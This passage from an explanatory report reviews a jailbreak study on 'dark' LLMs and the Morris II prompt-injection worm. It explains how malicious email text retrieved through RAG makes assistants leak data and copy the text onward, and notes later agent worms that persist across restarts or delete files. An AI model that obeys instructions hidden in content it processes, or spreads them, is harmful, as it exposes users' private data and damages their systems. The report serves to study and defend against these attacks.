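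The paper is only a few pages long. It does not name the models, state how many times the team tried the jailbreak or give success rates. It also does not explain how the team judged an answer to be harmful, or report whether anyone checked that the dangerous instructions were correct. There are good reasons to withhold the prompt, but the number of trials would not help an attacker. The paper therefore shows that a broad jailbreak existed in early 2025, but not how reliable it was or which developers had the weakest safeguards.

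In Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution*, Fire says that "every model we tested" gave illicit answers, a stronger claim than the paper's "nearly all". The university mentions only one major company that failed to reply, whereas several did not respond according to the paper. The paper's count may include smaller companies, although it describes the companies contacted as leading providers.

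The study that Ben-Gurion University's 2026 article *Clear and Present Danger* presents as new is probably the 2025 research. The article names no new paper and repeats the earlier findings, one company's failure to respond and most of the recommendations. It mainly adds Rokach's comment that awareness has grown over the past year and that some companies now test their own systems for weaknesses, though far less than he thinks necessary. The article is not evidence that the jailbreak still works on 2026 models.

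Fire and colleagues trace the vulnerability to "dark" material in the models' training text. This is partly right, since a model that never learned how to make a bomb has no stored instructions to reveal. But the dark material explains only what a jailbreak can extract, not why the model stops refusing. A model trained only on harmless text could still write a convincing fraudulent email, because this takes only ordinary writing skill. Rokach himself undercuts the claim in the university's first article, saying that newer models can "connect the dots" and produce harmful content from innocuous fragments.

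Some companies told the team that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and suggested other channels. That reply is weaker evidence of neglect than silence would have been. The paper doesn't record whether the team then used those channels, or whether any company later blocked the jailbreak. McDonald and Bar Or named the companies that fixed the flaw they described and gave the month of each fix, so their account is much easier to check.

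The flaw in encrypted replies is also easier to fix than the jailbreak, because a vendor can add padding without changing the model. A vendor can block one jailbreak prompt, but people can reword it, and no one knows how to make a model refuse every variant without also refusing many harmless requests. Some of the companies may therefore have seen the report as another example of a known problem. Still, the paper's complaint has some merit, because if the idea had been public for more than seven months, developers had plenty of time to test their models against it.

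A company can't recall a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, once it has published them. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it to stop refusing and share the result. The company can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. If it keeps the weights on its own servers instead, it can add a filter or replace the model for everyone at once. Fire and colleagues have good grounds for their position here, and the NCSC's warning of November 2026 supports them. According to Martin, the NCSC partly attributed attackers' lower costs to "cheap, capable open models".

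### The five proposals

Fire and colleagues' first proposal is to keep harmful material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a version of this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. The company then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws.

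Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the filtered model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still scored far above Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33%. This is probably because Moonshot kept the model's general coding ability, and finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing programs. Filtering may work better against specific facts, such as a recipe for an explosive, but this test did not measure that.

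Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the ability to attack depends on both the model and the software around it. They studied a system in which small AI agents worked together through a shared memory, and concluded that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient. They also found that common tests overstate the harm a model could do, so even Moonshot's 81% may be weak evidence about real attacks.

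The second proposal is an LLM firewall, a separate program that checks what goes into a model and what comes out. IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard are existing filters of this kind, and Fujitsu's guardrail, mentioned earlier, does a similar job. A firewall can catch a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model, and its operator can update it without retraining anything. It offers no protection when people run a model on their own computers, because they can leave the firewall out.

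Machine unlearning, the third proposal, removes particular material from what a trained model has learned, without retraining it from scratch. Fire and colleagues say that this could remove dangerous capabilities from "already-released models" if researchers perfect it. It could only work on models that a company still controls because, as the paper points out, no update can reach a copy on someone's laptop.

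Fourth, they want developers to keep red teams that constantly attack the developers' own models, to publish the results and to pay outsiders who find weaknesses. This is probably the most practical of the five, because it needs no new technology. The published results would also give outsiders the numbers that the "Dark LLMs" paper lacks. Rokach's comment in 2026 suggests that some companies have started this testing, but he gave no figures. In *Clear and Present Danger*, the university goes further by calling for independent tests and mandatory oversight.

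Lastly, Fire and colleagues propose raising public awareness. They want governments and schools to treat models without safeguards as a serious security risk, comparable to unlicensed weapons, and to restrict casual access to them, especially for minors. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a seller can refuse to hand over a gun, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them for free. Age checks on websites might keep some teenagers away from such models but would hardly stop a criminal who already has the files.

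## The Morris II worm and its link to Ben-Gurion University

The Morris II worm reaches AI models through email, whereas a jailbreak usually has to be typed into a chatbot. An attacker sends one email containing harmful text. An AI email assistant copies that text into new emails, and the assistants that receive them can copy it again.

### Who built it

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi first described Morris II in March 2024 in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. Cohen was at the Technion, a technical university in Haifa; Bitton was at the software company Intuit; and Nassi was at Cornell Tech in New York. Elgan credits those three organizations in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, an article on IBM's website.

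Two of the authors are linked to BGU through their earlier careers. Nassi was Elovici's doctoral student when he worked on the phantom attacks, and Ben-Gurion University described him at the time as a researcher at its Cyber Security Research Center. He now teaches electrical engineering at Tel Aviv University. He lists both the phantom study and the worm among his publications in *Dr. Ben Nassi*, his profile on Tel Aviv University's website.

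Bitton has three BGU degrees, including a doctorate, and was a principal research manager at the Cyber Security Research Center, according to InfoconDB's *Ron Bitton*. He also led research teams at Deutsche Telekom's laboratories, according to The Org's *Ron Bitton*. It is therefore fair to call Morris II the work of two Cyber@BGU alumni and a Technion researcher, but not a Cyber@BGU project.

### How one email becomes many

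A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. The researchers named Morris II after the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released on the early internet in 1988. Unlike traditional worms, which exploit errors in software, Morris II exploits the way language models treat text.

Morris II relies on prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as someone other than the user or the AI slipping malicious instructions into a conversation. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, which Morris II uses, the attacker puts them in a web page, document or email that someone else's application will read.

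It also depends on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which an application fetches stored documents and gives them to the model along with the user's request. An email assistant can use RAG to draft a reply that takes account of earlier correspondence. The application first converts each stored email into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the request. The test application for Morris II compared a request q with an email d by their cosine similarity:

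similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two texts are in meaning. The application fetches the emails with the highest scores.

Suppose an attacker emails Anna, who uses such an assistant. The assistant stores the email in its database with her others. A few days later, Anna asks it to draft a message to David, and it retrieves the attacker's email as relevant. The model treats the attacker's text as instructions, so it adds confidential details from Anna's other emails to the draft and copies the attacker's text into it. Anna sends the message, David's assistant stores it, and the same thing can happen when David next asks for a draft.

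Cohen and colleagues give four conditions that an application must meet to be at risk:

- It accepts messages from outside.
- It adds new messages to its database as they arrive.
- It can communicate with other copies of the application.
- It uses RAG to write the messages it sends them.

The researchers call Morris II a "zero-click" worm, meaning that the victim does not have to click on a link or open an attachment, because the assistant reads the infected email by itself. A person may still be involved. In the scenario above, Anna asks for the draft and presses send. An attacker may be able to hide the copied instructions from her, but the researchers acknowledge that the leaked data would stay visible. If the assistant sent replies automatically, she would not have the chance to notice the data before the email went out.

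The attacker also doesn't receive the stolen details. The model writes the email, but the application determines where it goes, so the details reach Anna's correspondents. The researchers say the purpose of such an attack is to embarrass people by exposing their information.

### Three versions of the study

The figures quoted for Morris II come from different versions of the work. In the March 2024 version, the researchers tested Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open-source model that handles images and text. They used malicious instructions, placed in text in some tests and in images in others, to make email assistants send spam and leak personal data. This version also covered applications that choose their next action based on the model's output, whether or not they use RAG.

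The January 2025 revision focused on RAG and measured how well the worm spread. The researchers used emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They picked 20 employees at random and built a database for each, containing 100 real emails, half sent and half received, plus the infected email. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote emails from a subject line, expanded drafts and answered messages, with 1,000 trials of each task.

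An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the infected email, the model reproduced the malicious text exactly, and the output leaked at least one piece of sensitive data. The researchers multiplied the success rates of these three steps to get a combined rate. When the assistant fetched 20 emails for each task, the combined rate was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts, and lower for emails written from a subject line. The researchers concluded that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails.

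That estimate depends heavily on the size of the test mailboxes. An assistant that fetched 20 emails at random from 101 would pick up the infected one about 20% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the model nearly always followed the malicious text after processing it, but not that the worm was especially likely to be retrieved. In a mailbox with 10,000 emails, a random choice of 20 would include the worm only once in 500 attempts. To spread at the reported rate in a real mailbox, a worm would have to match the user's requests far better than chance.

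A second experiment tested whether the text survived repeated copying. The researchers passed it along chains of 20 employees and assumed that each assistant retrieved it. The rate of copying and leaking stayed above 90% until the 11th step, then fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model received. The rate also varied by model, staying near 100% throughout with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falling to 64% by the 20th step with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

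The worm was less reliable at stealing data than at copying itself. When the researchers had it collect only email addresses, 26% of the addresses it returned were wrong when it had ten emails to search, and 37% were wrong when it had 100. Often the model had made up a plausible address from someone's name.

The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), appeared in October 2025 at ACM CCS, a leading computer security conference. Its abstract renames the worm RAGworm and adds propaganda and the promotion of content to the things it can make assistants do. It also reports that each client (one user's copy of the application) compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. This roughly fits the earlier estimate of one new client per five emails. At that rate, 20 would take about 100 emails, which a busy office worker might get through in that time, but the emails would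 have to go to 20 different people who all used a vulnerable assistant.

### The Virtual Donkey

The January 2025 version also proposes a defense, which the researchers named the Virtual Donkey after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. A worm has to copy itself, so an infected email, unlike most ordinary replies, should share long stretches of text with one of the emails the model has just read.

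The guardrail compares the model's output with each input email using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts exact runs of shared words, METEOR allows for small variations in wording, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The guardrail keeps the highest score on each measure and passes the three to a simple classifier. If the classifier detects a worm, the application warns the user, who decides whether to send the email. The check is quick and takes little computing power because it doesn't run a language model a second time.

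On test data in which half the outputs contained the worm, the Virtual Donkey had a true-positive rate (TPR) of 1.0, meaning that it caught every worm. Its false-positive rate (FPR) was 0.015, or about one false alarm for every 66 harmless emails. How useful this is depends on p, the share of emails that contain a worm:

share of alerts that are real = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If one email in 1,000 contains the worm, the guardrail catches it but also flags about 15 of the 999 harmless ones, so only one alert in 16, or about 6%, is real. In the researchers' test, where half the emails contained the worm, the figure would be over 98%. In ordinary use, worms would probably be much rarer than one in 1,000, so nearly every alert would be false and people would soon ignore them.

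The guardrail still worked well when the worm was changed. Its AUC (the score described earlier for fake-scan detectors) was between 0.99 and 1 on malicious tasks it had not seen in training, and at least 0.96 with 20 unfamiliar jailbreaks. It did worse on a different email dataset, the emails Hillary Clinton sent and received as US secretary of state, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.97 depending on the overlap measures used. The abstract's description of the guardrail as "robust" against a different email dataset is generous for a score of 0.79.

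Cohen and colleagues did not test their defense against attackers who know how it works, and they say such attackers might get past it. They considered other defenses, but each has a drawback. A second language model could inspect every email, but this would be slow and expensive. An assistant could store only emails from known senders, but its drafts would then draw on less information. A limit on length would flag many long, harmless emails, and a jailbreak detector would probably miss new jailbreaks.

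### How far the results apply

The researchers tested the worm in a small email application that they built from public example code and connected to commercial models. They did not release it into anyone's real email. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace also draft emails, but the researchers did not test the worm on those products in the January 2025 experiments. A commercial assistant may have filters, or rules about which emails it retrieves, that the test application lacked.

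Later attacks on real products weaken this objection. One of Nassi's later studies used a calendar invitation to take control of Google's assistant and, through it, devices in a home. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that let a malicious web form hijack AI agents and steal customer data. Salesforce had fixed them before the disclosure. Neither attack was a worm, but both show that commercial assistants can follow instructions hidden in the material they process.

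The models are also old. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, though this improvement may not carry over to instructions inside a stored email. A worm can also spread when most of its attempts fail. If each infected assistant writes 100 emails and 2% of them infect someone new, it causes two new infections on average, which is enough for the worm to keep growing.

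The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the worm but did not hold them responsible. They blamed the design of applications that let a stranger's email influence what the assistant later writes to other people. They are largely right, because a developer could stop the worm from spreading by changing what the assistant stores or by keeping untrusted text away from the model when it writes to others. But the model matters too, since in their tests the worm survived 20 steps much better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

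### Self-spreading attacks since Morris II

BGU has a more direct tie to one of the follow-up studies, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). Oleg Brodt, Cyber@BGU's head of research and development, wrote it with Nassi, Elad Feldman of Tel Aviv University and the security expert Bruce Schneier. *The Promptware Kill Chain* argues that prompt injection has become a way of delivering malware. It divides such attacks into seven stages, from getting text into a model's input to doing the final damage, and examines 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 covered four or more stages, and Morris II was the first to cover five. The 2023 attacks had covered two or three, and none of them had spread from one victim to another.

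The 2026 attacks target AI agents, which can edit files and run programs as well as write text. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on a widely used framework for running such agents. A single message changes an agent's configuration so that the malicious instructions survive a restart, and the agent then passes them to every new agent it encounters. The attack succeeded 63% of the time overall. The researchers also examined public configurations of the framework and found that the controls that would have stopped the worm were switched off in all of them. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the infection spreads between different frameworks through files that agents save and later reload, without human involvement.

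In June 2026, OpenAI found prompts that could make its own models copy them, and it published the result in September. According to Cross, an automated attacker called GPT-Red got agents to copy malicious text into emails, files and code comments, and in one case to delete a folder of reports first. One test used GPT-5.5, so the weakness also affected a model newer than those of 2024. OpenAI's examples show a single agent reproducing the text, not a chain of infected agents. The company said it was publishing because the type of attack was new, although Morris II had demonstrated it more than two years earlier.

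Morris II is a piece of text that an AI assistant copies, but other researchers use "AI worm" to mean a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each computer it finds. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It runs the model on machines it has already taken over, so no AI company can cut off its access. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security weaknesses. On average, it gained control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20, or 62% of the network. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

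Anthropic described a similar danger in October 2026. According to Mousicos (2026) in *AI Worms*, its researchers showed that a program could split itself across 15 Android TV boxes and use a little computing power from each. Anthropic expected such worms to be "months away". Mousicos writes that the company's report was the first to identify the threat, but Guan and colleagues had published their experiment in June.

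None of these studies reports a self-copying prompt spreading among the public's email assistants or agents. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) studied an attack in which instructions lie dormant in many agents until a trigger makes them destroy data. He reviewed the evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no public case of the full attack, but he did find real incidents involving some of its components, including worms that spread through software packages. The attack is more elaborate than Morris II, so the lack of a public case doesn't rule out a simpler worm that nobody has reported.

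The lack of a known outbreak is also only weak evidence that current defenses work, because the *AgentWorm* researchers found few of them switched on. Attackers may have had little reason to use a worm like Morris II, which sends them none of the data it exposes. A worm that can run programs on the machines it infects would be much more useful to them.
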